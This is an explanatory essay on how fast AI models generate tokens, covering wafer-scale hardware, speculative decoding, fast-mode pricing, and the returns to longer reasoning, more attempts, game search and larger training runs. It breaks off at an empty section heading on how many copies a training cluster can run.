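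Another approach is to put the weights on the same piece of silicon as the processors. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but the company Cerebras keeps the wafer whole. According to Cerebras (2026), each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 processor cores and can send them 21 petabytes of data a second, thousands of times the memory bandwidth of a GPU. A large model needs several wafers. Each wafer stores a few consecutive layers and passes its result to the next, so the wafers exchange data once per group of layers instead of several times per layer.

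On-chip memory is expensive and takes up a lot of space. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) estimated in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that a one-wafer system costs about $450,000 to build, yet it holds less than a sixth as much data as the memory attached to one current GPU. Cerebras cannot expect smaller transistors to solve the problem. Its second wafer held 40 gigabytes, up from 18 in the first, but the third added only 4 more, because on-chip memory cells have almost stopped shrinking.

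A developer can also speed up a model by reducing the amount of weight data it has to read. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes cuts the data read to a quarter, though rounding the weights too coarsely makes the output worse. A model with fewer active weights is also faster, but usually less capable. In February 2026, OpenAI released a smaller programming model that writes over 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras wafers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*.

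Speculative decoding produces more tokens each time the large model's weights are read. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which it can do because the drafted tokens are already there, like the words of a user's question. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it would not have written, and replaces that one with its own. If the first three drafted tokens are right, one pass yields four tokens. Epoch AI found that drafting can double the speed at no extra cost and with no loss of quality. It reduces the number of serial passes through the large model, and works best when the next few tokens are easy to guess.

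Combining these methods can make a GPU system much faster. In May 2025, a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs ran Llama 4 Maverick at over 1,000 tokens a second for a single user in a test by Artificial Analysis, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Reports Blackwell Surpasses 1000 TPS/User Barrier with Llama 4 Maverick* (2025). The model has 400 billion weights but activates only about 17 billion for each token, and Nvidia had trained a drafting model to go with it.

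### One fast stream or many slow ones

A GPU can use each weight it reads for many streams at once. Erdil calculated that an A100 running the 7-billion-weight model can handle about 150 streams before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Up to that point, adding streams barely slows the others. With 150 streams, each still gets 145 tokens a second, and the chip produces about 22,000 a second in total.

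In practice, the extra users do slow one another down. A model stores notes on every earlier token and rereads them to write each new one. The streams share the weights, but each has its own notes, so each added stream gives the chip more to read. The notes can be very long. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from programming agents and found that a typical one contained 96,000 tokens. In models with experts, extra streams also increase the share of the weights that the chip must read before any stream can move on. If each token uses one expert in sixteen, a single stream needs only a sixteenth of the expert weights at each step, while 32 unrelated streams need about 87% of them by Erdil's formula. When the model runs on many chips, extra streams also increase the data those chips must exchange.

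An operator who wants a very fast stream therefore has to run fewer streams on the machine, which raises each stream's share of the machine's cost. The eight-GPU server that gave one user 1,000 tokens a second could produce 72,000 a second in total when Nvidia set it up for throughput. If it ran only the one fast stream, it would produce less than 2% of that total.

Better hardware reduces the throughput lost by serving each user faster. Xie and colleagues found that Nvidia's newer GB300 systems have about 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user gets 40 tokens a second, and 100 times when each user gets 120. The gap is larger at the higher speed because H100s can then serve very few users.

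AI companies charge more for faster service. OpenAI halves the standard token price of *GPT-6 Astra* for customers who let it process their requests in batches. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode* charges twice the standard rate for up to 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic charged six times the standard price for a similar speed-up of its Opus 4.6 model. According to measurements by the model marketplace OpenRouter, which Xie and colleagues published in May 2026, Anthropic's fast service at first delivered over 100 tokens a second, compared with about 40 for the standard service, but had since slowed to about 70. Many customers still thought it was worth the money. At Xie's firm, SemiAnalysis, 80% of spending on AI in April went on the fast version, and many engineers refused to switch to a newer, more capable model that lacked a fast mode.

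### Ultrafast and the wafer-scale systems

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 13, 2026) announced a service running GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's most capable model at the time, at up to 750 tokens a second for a small group of customers. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. According to Cerebras, the service runs on its wafers with the same weights and numerical precision as the standard version. The extra speed therefore comes from the hardware rather than a smaller model.

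Both companies were selling the service, and "up to" describes the best case. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) compared Ultrafast with rival models using speeds measured by Artificial Analysis. It found Ultrafast 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8. These ratios imply about 68 tokens a second for Fable 5 and about 150 for the Opus fast mode.

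Memory bandwidth no longer explains the speed limit on these wafers. Reading all 44 gigabytes on a wafer takes about 2 microseconds, and passing a result to the next wafer took about 5 microseconds on the systems then in use. If a model filled twenty wafers, these two steps would take about 140 microseconds per token, which would allow some 7,000 tokens a second. At 750 tokens a second, each token takes 1,333 microseconds. The rest of the time presumably goes on calculations within each layer that have to wait for one another, and on sharing the wafers with other users. Sharing is hard to avoid because a single stream uses only one wafer at a time, leaving the other nineteen idle.

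Five days after the Ultrafast preview, Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4 system and advertised speeds up to 30 times those of GPU systems. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports that in one test it produced over 4,400 tokens a second with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model far smaller than the leading ones. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that the 30-fold claim is based on this one model and a comparison with GPU systems that Cerebras did not name. Cerebras also said that the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens a second on models with more than 10 trillion weights, but it extrapolated that figure from internal tests.

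*Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) compares Cerebras's claimed speed with its claimed bandwidth. Cerebras claims that each wafer has about 2,000 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's newest GPU, so even a 30-fold gain in speed would be small by comparison. Xie, Shan and Chu forecast that the largest models will run at 2,000 tokens a second on the older system and 4,000 on the CS-4. These forecasts look high, because OpenAI advertised 750 tokens a second for the older system.

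They also expected Blackwell GPUs to reach at most about 200 tokens a second on leading models, and about 100 in normal use. Within two months, on October 1, Harris (2026), writing for Nvidia in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, announced that OpenAI's next model was running on ordinary Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times its standard speed. Harris didn't give the speed in tokens per second, but the top speed is above 200 unless the standard speed is 25 or less. OpenAI credited its internal models with helping to optimise the software, which is a modest case of AI making AI faster without new chips.

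This speed is expensive. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a million tokens of output from GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 at the standard rate and $120 on Ultrafast. The Ultrafast price rises to $240, six times the standard rate, in March 2027. But the cost of supplying fast tokens may fall. GPUs can process a long question efficiently because all its tokens are available at the start, which leaves the wafers free to generate the answer. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reported that dividing the work this way gave five times the output per megawatt on the 120-billion-weight open model, at the same speed per stream.

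### Why clock rates stopped rising

For decades, programs got faster every few years because processor clock speeds rose. Intel's desktop chips went from 1 gigahertz in 2000 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips reach only about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts, and the GPUs that run AI models run at about 2 gigahertz.

Heat ended the growth in clock speeds. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy in proportion to CV², where C is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge is needed to switch it) and V is the voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to shrink transistors without overheating the chip. If engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage to 70%, each switch uses 0.7 × 0.7², or about 34%, of the energy. The clock can then run 1.43 times as fast, so each transistor gives off about half as much heat per second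 as before. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so that area gives off about the same amount of heat as before.

By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage at this pace. At low voltages a transistor doesn't switch off completely, and the leaking current heats the chip even when the transistor is idle. If the voltage stays the same, the same shrink and the same increase in clock rate double the heat from each square millimetre. Chipmakers therefore kept clock rates nearly level and used the extra transistors to build more processor cores, which raised throughput much more than serial speed.

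A company can still get somewhat higher clock speeds if it pays for the extra power and cooling. The CS-4 uses the same wafer design as its predecessor but runs its clock twice as fast. Xie, Shan and Chu estimated that this almost doubles each wafer's power draw, so the work it does per watt has hardly improved.

### Training is serial too

To train a model, computers run it on a batch of text, work out how each weight should change to improve the output, and adjust all the weights slightly. The next batch starts from the adjusted weights. A large run can involve a hundred thousand or more of these updates, one after another.

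More chips can process a larger batch in the same time. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change, so training needs fewer updates. But once the estimate is good, more text hardly improves it. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI put this into a formula in 2018:

updates needed = U × (1 + c/b).

Here b is the batch size, U is the number of updates that would be needed even with unlimited batches, and c is the critical batch size, at which training takes twice that many updates. Suppose U is 50,000 and c is 10 million tokens. With batches of 10 million tokens, the run takes 100,000 updates and processes a trillion tokens. With ten times as many chips and batches of 100 million tokens, it takes 55,000 updates and processes 5.5 trillion tokens. The larger run uses 5.5 times the computation to finish in 55% of the time, and adding chips to enlarge the batch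 further could never bring the updates below 50,000. The critical batch size grows as the model improves, so larger batches become more useful later in training.

Extra chips can instead make each update quicker, up to a point. Every update has to pass forwards and then backwards through all the layers, and the chips have to exchange results along the way. If a run makes 100,000 updates in 90 days, each takes 78 seconds, while the unavoidable delays in passing through a hundred layers and back could add up to well under a second. The run could therefore be far shorter if those delays were the only limit. But if a developer spread each update over enough chips to get near that speed, most of the chips would be waiting for data from the others.

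The speed of a single stream matters more when a model learns by attempting problems, because it has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 31 minutes at 54 tokens a second. A thousand rounds of such attempts, each starting from the weights the last round produced, would take three weeks, however many attempts ran side by side. At 750 tokens a second, they would take about 37 hours. Developers can save some of this time by starting new attempts before the last update is finished, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself.

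### Comparing tokens with human thought

Epoch AI puts human reading speed at about 10 tokens a second, which developers once treated as fast enough for a chatbot. People speak at around 150 words a minute, or a little over 3 tokens a second. At 750 tokens a second, a model writes 75 times as fast as a person reads and more than 200 times as fast as a person talks.

These ratios compare the speed of producing words, which can differ from the speed of thinking. A chess master may see a good move at a glance and need a minute to explain it, while a model might write thousands of tokens to find the same move. In other cases the model has the advantage, such as when it directly translates a sentence that a person would have to translate by looking up each word.

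AI's speed advantage over neurons is smaller when measured in sequential steps than in clock ticks. A model with 96 layers, the size in Liu and colleagues' example, goes through about 5,200 layers a second at 54 tokens a second, and 72,000 at 750. By this rough count, the model is roughly 25 to 50 times as fast as a neuron firing 100 to 200 times a second at the standard speed, and 360 to 720 times as fast at the higher speed. Even the lead at the higher speed, though large, is tens of thousands of times smaller than the ten-million-fold ratio between clock ticks and nerve impulses.

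How long a model takes to match a piece of human work depends as much on how many tokens it needs as on how fast it produces them. Suppose a person takes four hours to write a short report. If a model needs 50,000 tokens of reasoning and text to write an equally good one, it finishes in about 15 minutes at the standard speed and in just over a minute at 750 tokens a second. If it needs a million tokens, it takes 22 minutes at the faster speed but more than five hours at the standard speed, which is longer than the person took.

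## What longer thinking and more attempts buy

A faster model can deliver the same answer sooner or do more thinking in the same time. A stream running at 54 tokens a second produces about 194,000 tokens in an hour, and one running at 750 produces 2.7 million. The extra tokens make the model more capable only if they lead to better answers.

A system can use extra computation for one long chain of reasoning, building on and correcting its earlier work. It can also make many separate attempts at the problem and choose among the results. Separate attempts can run in parallel on machines of ordinary speed, so if they worked as well as one long chain, a developer could get the same improvement by adding more of those machines.

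### Many attempts and a way to choose

Suppose a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
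| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that scores 50% on a test might have an even chance of solving each problem, in which case ten attempts at each would almost always include a right answer. But it might always solve half of the problems and never the rest, so extra attempts would add nothing.

Real tests mix problems with different values of p. If a test has as many problems with a p between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and so on down, each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly one more group within reach and raises the score by about the same amount. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which each new problem often takes exponentially more computation once the easy ones are solved, so performance levels off at any practical computing budget.

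A right answer among a thousand attempts is useful only if someone can pick it out. One method is to take the most common answer. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, this method will almost always be right given enough attempts. But if 20% are right and 35% make the same mistake, more attempts make the method more likely to fail.

A checker can pick out a rare right answer that would lose a vote among the attempts, but it has to be very accurate. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts on average 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. More attempts don't improve these odds. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues,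 2026) cites earlier work that found such a limit.

OpenAI published results for both methods in 2024, when it announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length. On that year's AIME problems, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose from 1,000. Later that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI test with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. In all three comparisons, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the score by an average of five or six percentage points.

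### One chain or many at the same budget

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared parallel and sequential attempts by five open models with the same token budget. The models worked on AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The budget allowed three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. Parallel attempts were independent, and a vote decided the answer. In the sequential version, the model saw its earlier attempts and tried to improve on them.

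Averaged over the five models, the scores were:

| Test | Method | 3 attempts | 6 attempts | 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Sequential | 51% | 65% | 64% |
| AIME 2025 | Parallel | 37% | 41% | 45% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sequential | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Parallel | 64% | 67% | 67% |

Sequential attempts outperformed parallel ones in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential attempts and 30% with six parallel ones.

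The limit of 4,096 tokens probably explains much of that gap. A hard competition problem can take far more tokens than that, so an independent attempt may run out before it reaches an answer, while a sequential attempt can continue from where the last one stopped. The gap on the science questions was only four or five points, and more than half of it came from Qwen3-235B. The sequential gains also ended early. On AIME 2025, going from three attempts to six added 14 points, and the next three added nothing.

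Sequential reasoning has a clearer advantage when a task consists of many dependent steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how well Google's Gemma 3 models carry out a long series of steps. Taking a vote among several answers written without a chain of thought helped only slightly. Writing out a chain of thought helped far more, even though the two methods used the same number of tokens. This agrees with the theory of serial depth, since adding more attempts does not increase the number of sequential steps within each one.

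On other tasks the result is reversed. Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which a single chain of thought, past a certain length, did worse than parallel attempts with the same budget. Their own experiments, on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and the use of apps and computer terminals, limited each method's tokens but didn't make the methods use the same amount. On 60 mathematics problems, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one answer, 48 when it criticised and revised that answer, and 52 when it wrote three answers and picked one. Writing three answers and picking one cost nearly twice as much as revising.

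Choosing the right answer mattered as much as producing it. On the same problems, the model Qwen3-Next produced at least one right answer to 38 but submitted a right answer to only 30, compared with 31 when it answered once. In programming, the average score rose by 6.2 points when models wrote two programs and kept whichever passed more of the examples supplied with the task. When the models wrote three programs and chose by reading them, the average fell by 8.6 points, mostly because they often failed to name a choice. Keeping the first program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points.

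Yang and colleagues also give a simple condition for when revising helps. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The score changes by

(1 − p)r − pd,

which is positive only if p is less than r/(r + d). If revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it helps a model that starts below 80% and harms one that starts above. If those rates stayed the same, repeating the revision would bring either model closer and closer to 80%. A model that thinks for longer would then need to get better at noticing its own mistakes to go any higher.

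More reasoning has brought little benefit on the agent tasks in these studies. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped every two turns to review its progress, it completed 55 of 160 app tasks, compared with 78 without the reviews. An agent can't always discard a failed attempt and start again, as it could with a proof, because some actions in an app can't be undone. In another study that Yang and colleagues cite, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and test.

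Extra thinking did not make up for a weaker model either. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems with one attempt at each, for about 10 cents a problem. DeepSeek solved 52 at best, for about 18 cents a problem at peak prices. On the app tasks, Opus completed 148 and DeepSeek at most 82.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Models do worse on some tasks the longer they think. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no such effect on standard arithmetic tests, where accuracy stayed high, so the researchers designed tasks to produce it. One type was a simple counting question surrounded by irrelevant details, which gave a model more chances to get distracted as it kept reasoning. Because the researchers designed these tasks to cause the problem, the results show that it exists but not how common it is.

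*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) cites other work in which longer chains of reasoning often lowered accuracy, and describes a method that takes a vote among only the shortest attempts. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains that such methods are used because wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. But a model may write more because it is already failing to solve the problem, in which case stopping it sooner wouldn't help it find the answer.

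Experiments that force a model to keep reasoning are better evidence of whether longer reasoning causes higher accuracy. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method that blocks the signal that ends a model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so that the model reconsiders. Accuracy rose as the researchers let the model reason longer, and the trend continued to some extent when they stopped it from finishing two, four and six times.

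Training can also change whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer, and ordinary training on right answers gave erratic results. When training also rewarded good reasoning, longer chains helped, but only up to 35 to 40 tokens. The useful length of a chain therefore depends on both the task and the model, and faster generation does not make a longer chain useful.

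### The computation behind the 2026 mathematics

AI systems solved many open mathematical problems in 2026, some of them after long runs. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

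OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. A single stream at 54 tokens a second produces about 580,000 tokens in three hours, so even the low end of their estimate implies a faster model or several streams at once.

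The average excludes unsuccessful attempts. If those also took three hours each, the 4,000 attempts used 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours per result.

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, separately estimated the computation used to solve nine problems that had usable data. The average was 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per solution, worth about $110, and the highest figure was 50 times the lowest. Binder calls these figures highly uncertain.

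One famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, took far more computation. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could ever break down into infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that a group of 10,000 OpenAI agents showed in September 2026 that it can. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents wrote approximately 130 billion tokens, and Binder estimates the computation at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 24,000 times the average for the other nine problems.

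A single stream would need 76 years to write 130 billion tokens at 54 tokens a second, and five and a half years at 750 tokens a second. If all 10,000 agents worked on the problem throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens at 41 tokens a second. That is an ordinary speed for one stream, so the agents finished in days because there were so many of them. OpenAI has not shown how many agents the solution needed, or how much of the work had to happen in sequence.

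Even less is known about the computation behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's Claude models. The timeline in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) runs from October 6 to November 16. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge did not disclose the computing resources. The version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, has 17.4 million lines. At ten tokens a line, one stream producing 54 tokens a second would take 37 days just to write it, so many streams almost certainly worked in parallel.

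These totals show what a large amount of computation can achieve, but not how much worse the same models would have done with a tenth of it. Measuring that difference requires repeated runs at different budgets, which are much easier to do with games.

### Search in chess and Hex

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead through possible replies and estimating how good the resulting positions are. Under a fixed time limit, doubling its computer's speed has the same effect as doubling its thinking time. Elo points measure players' strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64% on average, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above scores about 91%.

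In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who had helped build the chess machine Belle, found that doubling the computing power added about 100 points to a chess program's rating. A program of that period had to examine about 5.5 times as many positions to look one move further ahead, and the extra move was worth about 250 points. Because each such multiplication of the work adds the same depth, the rating rises by a similar amount with each doubling of speed rather than in proportion to speed.

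Each doubling of search adds fewer rating points as a program gets stronger. For Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while going from 2 million to 4 million added 79. For Stockfish 8, released in 2016, having 90 seconds instead of 45 added only about 14 points, measured over 100 games, which are too few for a precise figure. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on a computer chess forum, Blass puts the gain for the top programs of the time at almost zero.

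Part of this decline is due to chess itself. Two very strong programs draw most of their games, so even a real improvement produces few extra wins, and no program can do better than perfect play. Blass suggests that doubling the speed might help more in a version of chess without draws. Guid and Bratko ran three chess programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the decline also depended on the positions and on how good each program was at evaluating them.

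In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied how search trades off against training in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of the games.

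Jones then varied how much each trained network searched per move, from one position to 512. Ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search. Ten times more search added about 425 points, as much as about seven times more training compute. Each network eventually stopped improving as its search grew. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to the results from smaller searches and accurately predicted the effect of larger ones.

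Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain, and explained the near-even trade by noting that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position the program might meet. But a developer trains the program once and runs search at every move. More search is therefore the better use of compute when a program faces a few very important problems, and more training is better when it will face millions of ordinary ones.

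Developers of language models face a similar choice about how to divide computation between training a model and making repeated attempts with it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best plan is to train a model on more text than is usual for its size. A small model trained for longer takes less computation to run than a larger one, so the developer can make more attempts with the same amount of computation.

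### What a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up would be worth

In most of these cases, performance follows a curve of the form

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

until it levels off. Here b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and a hundredfold increase gives 2b. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 included a chart with this shape for a single chain of thought: accuracy on AIME rose in a roughly straight line each time the computation grew by the same factor.

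If a faster system spends all of its extra speed on thinking or searching within the same time limit, the evidence above implies gains like these:

| Case | Ten times the speed | A hundred times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| A problem with a 1% chance per attempt and a perfect checker | 9.6% chance of success | 63% |
| o3 on ARC-AGI, starting from 75.7% | about 81% | about 86% |
| Hex, well short of perfect play | scores 92% against its slower self | 99% |
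| Stockfish 8 at 45 seconds | scores 57% at most | 63% at most |

The same speed-up improves play a great deal in Hex and very little in modern chess because the Hex programs still had much to gain from search. More attempts also help a lot on a mathematical problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, a hundredfold speed-up allows a hundred attempts in the same time, but the model's overall chance of solving the problem is still only about one in ten thousand.

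Using extra speed to finish sooner has a more predictable benefit than using it to get better answers. If nothing else held them up, agents running a hundred times faster would have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 53 minutes instead of 88 hours. Using the same speedup to get better answers would move them only two tenfold steps up the curve.

Longer thinking also costs more. OpenAI currently charges three times as much per token for its fastest service. At that ratio, an hour of thinking at 14 times the speed costs 42 times as much as an hour at the standard speed.

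A small rise in a score can still matter a lot in long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and every one must be right, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of jobs. At 99.9%, it completes 90%. Thinking a little longer at every step could therefore make an unreliable system useful, provided that the extra thinking reduces errors.

### Tasks without a checker

Nearly all of these curves come from tasks with a definite right answer or a winner. A sceptic can object that most valuable work has neither. No program can check a business plan or a new scientific concept in a few seconds, so a system would have trouble choosing the best of a thousand attempts.

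This is a strong objection to relying on many attempts. A vote needs answers that match exactly, so it can't choose between business plans, and the programming experiment shows how much the choice can depend on an outside test. The objection is weaker against a longer chain of reasoning, because a model can follow up an idea or repair a plan without choosing among finished versions, though it still has to recognise its mistakes. The studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed found that models rarely improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside feedback, and that feedback from tools or running a program helps more.

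The mathematical results are a partial answer. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. Binder estimates that writing one costs $940 on average, over eight times as much as solving a problem. Yet by October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, out of results on 372 problems, so the model could evidently judge most of its own long arguments well. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of self-checking, because a careful reader can check an argument line by line even without a computer.

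In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. That would cover a lot of engineering, though some tests would take much longer than checking a proof.

Even measuring the benefit of longer thinking is difficult when nobody can readily test the work. Sharma and Chopra also had their models write jokes, with the same token budget for sequential and parallel attempts. They measured how much the jokes differed from one another and how varied the vocabulary was, but neither measure shows whether the jokes were funny.

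## What added hardware buys: larger models and more copies

Suppose an AI company gets ten times as many chips. By the end of the day, it can run ten times as many copies of its current model, if it has enough work for them. It can also let each copy think longer or make more attempts, though the returns are uneven, as already seen in mathematics, chess and Hex. Or it can train a larger model, which takes months and much more data but may solve problems that the current model cannot.

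### Training a larger model

Developers track training progress with a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. The loss never reaches zero because some of what people write is unpredictable.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same percentage. Researchers call regularities like this scaling laws. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and fitted a more detailed formula:

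loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss due to unpredictability in the text, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. The computation grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute does best to multiply both by about 3.2, the square root of ten. The loss then falls to 1.86, and the avoidable part, everything above 1.69, shrinks by 29%. Another tenfold increase in compute would remove 29% of the remaining avoidable loss.

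The first tenfold step raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token from 14.4% to 15.5%, where the maximum is 18.5%. Because most tokens are easy, a small change in the average can hide a large change on the few tokens that depend on following an argument. The formula predicts the loss but not what a model with that loss can do. In Hex, where skill is easy to measure, a program with ten times the training compute of its opponent won about 95% of games.

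Ten times as many chips can do ten times the computation in the same period, so a 90-day training run still takes about 90 days. Finding enough training data may be harder. If each new model uses ten times the computation of the last, the scaling formula implies that a developer that used 20 trillion tokens for its last model needs about 63 trillion for the next and 200 trillion for the one after. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. Developers can add text written by models and practice problems with checkable answers, but the formula describes ordinary text and may not hold for these.

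Leading developers rarely publish the size, data and loss of their newest models, so outsiders cannot check whether the same curve still fits. The models have kept improving through 2026, but developers changed their methods and data at the same time as their hardware, so outsiders cannot tell from the improvement how much each contributed.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

After training a model on text, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts practice problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the results depend on the amount of computation. They found that the share of new mathematics problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

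R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, and M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model that has used a tenth of M has made 9% of its possible gain. Ten times the compute brings it to 50%, a hundred times to 91%, and a thousand times to 99%. How much a tenfold increase in compute helps therefore depends almost entirely on where the model starts on the curve.

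Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The height of the ceiling depended on the training method and the size of the model. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of extra hardware would have brought the less precise version to 61%.

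According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most runs end long before scores level off. In that range, the score rises by about the same amount each time the compute doubles. The paper's predictions were highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute, but varied more in coding and planning. A company that decides to use ten times the compute is extrapolating much further.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that no scaling law holds for every environment in which a system might learn. A model trained on text learns from a fixed body of data, while a system that learns by acting changes its own data whenever its behaviour changes. The paper's experiments used the computer game Craftax rather than language models.

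Early gains from reinforcement learning also took unusually little compute. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, whose reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as its training on text. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the model's total training compute by about a third, and a hundred times as much would have multiplied it by 4.6. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute, another tenfold increase in it needs nearly ten times the hardware.

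### How many copies a training cluster can run

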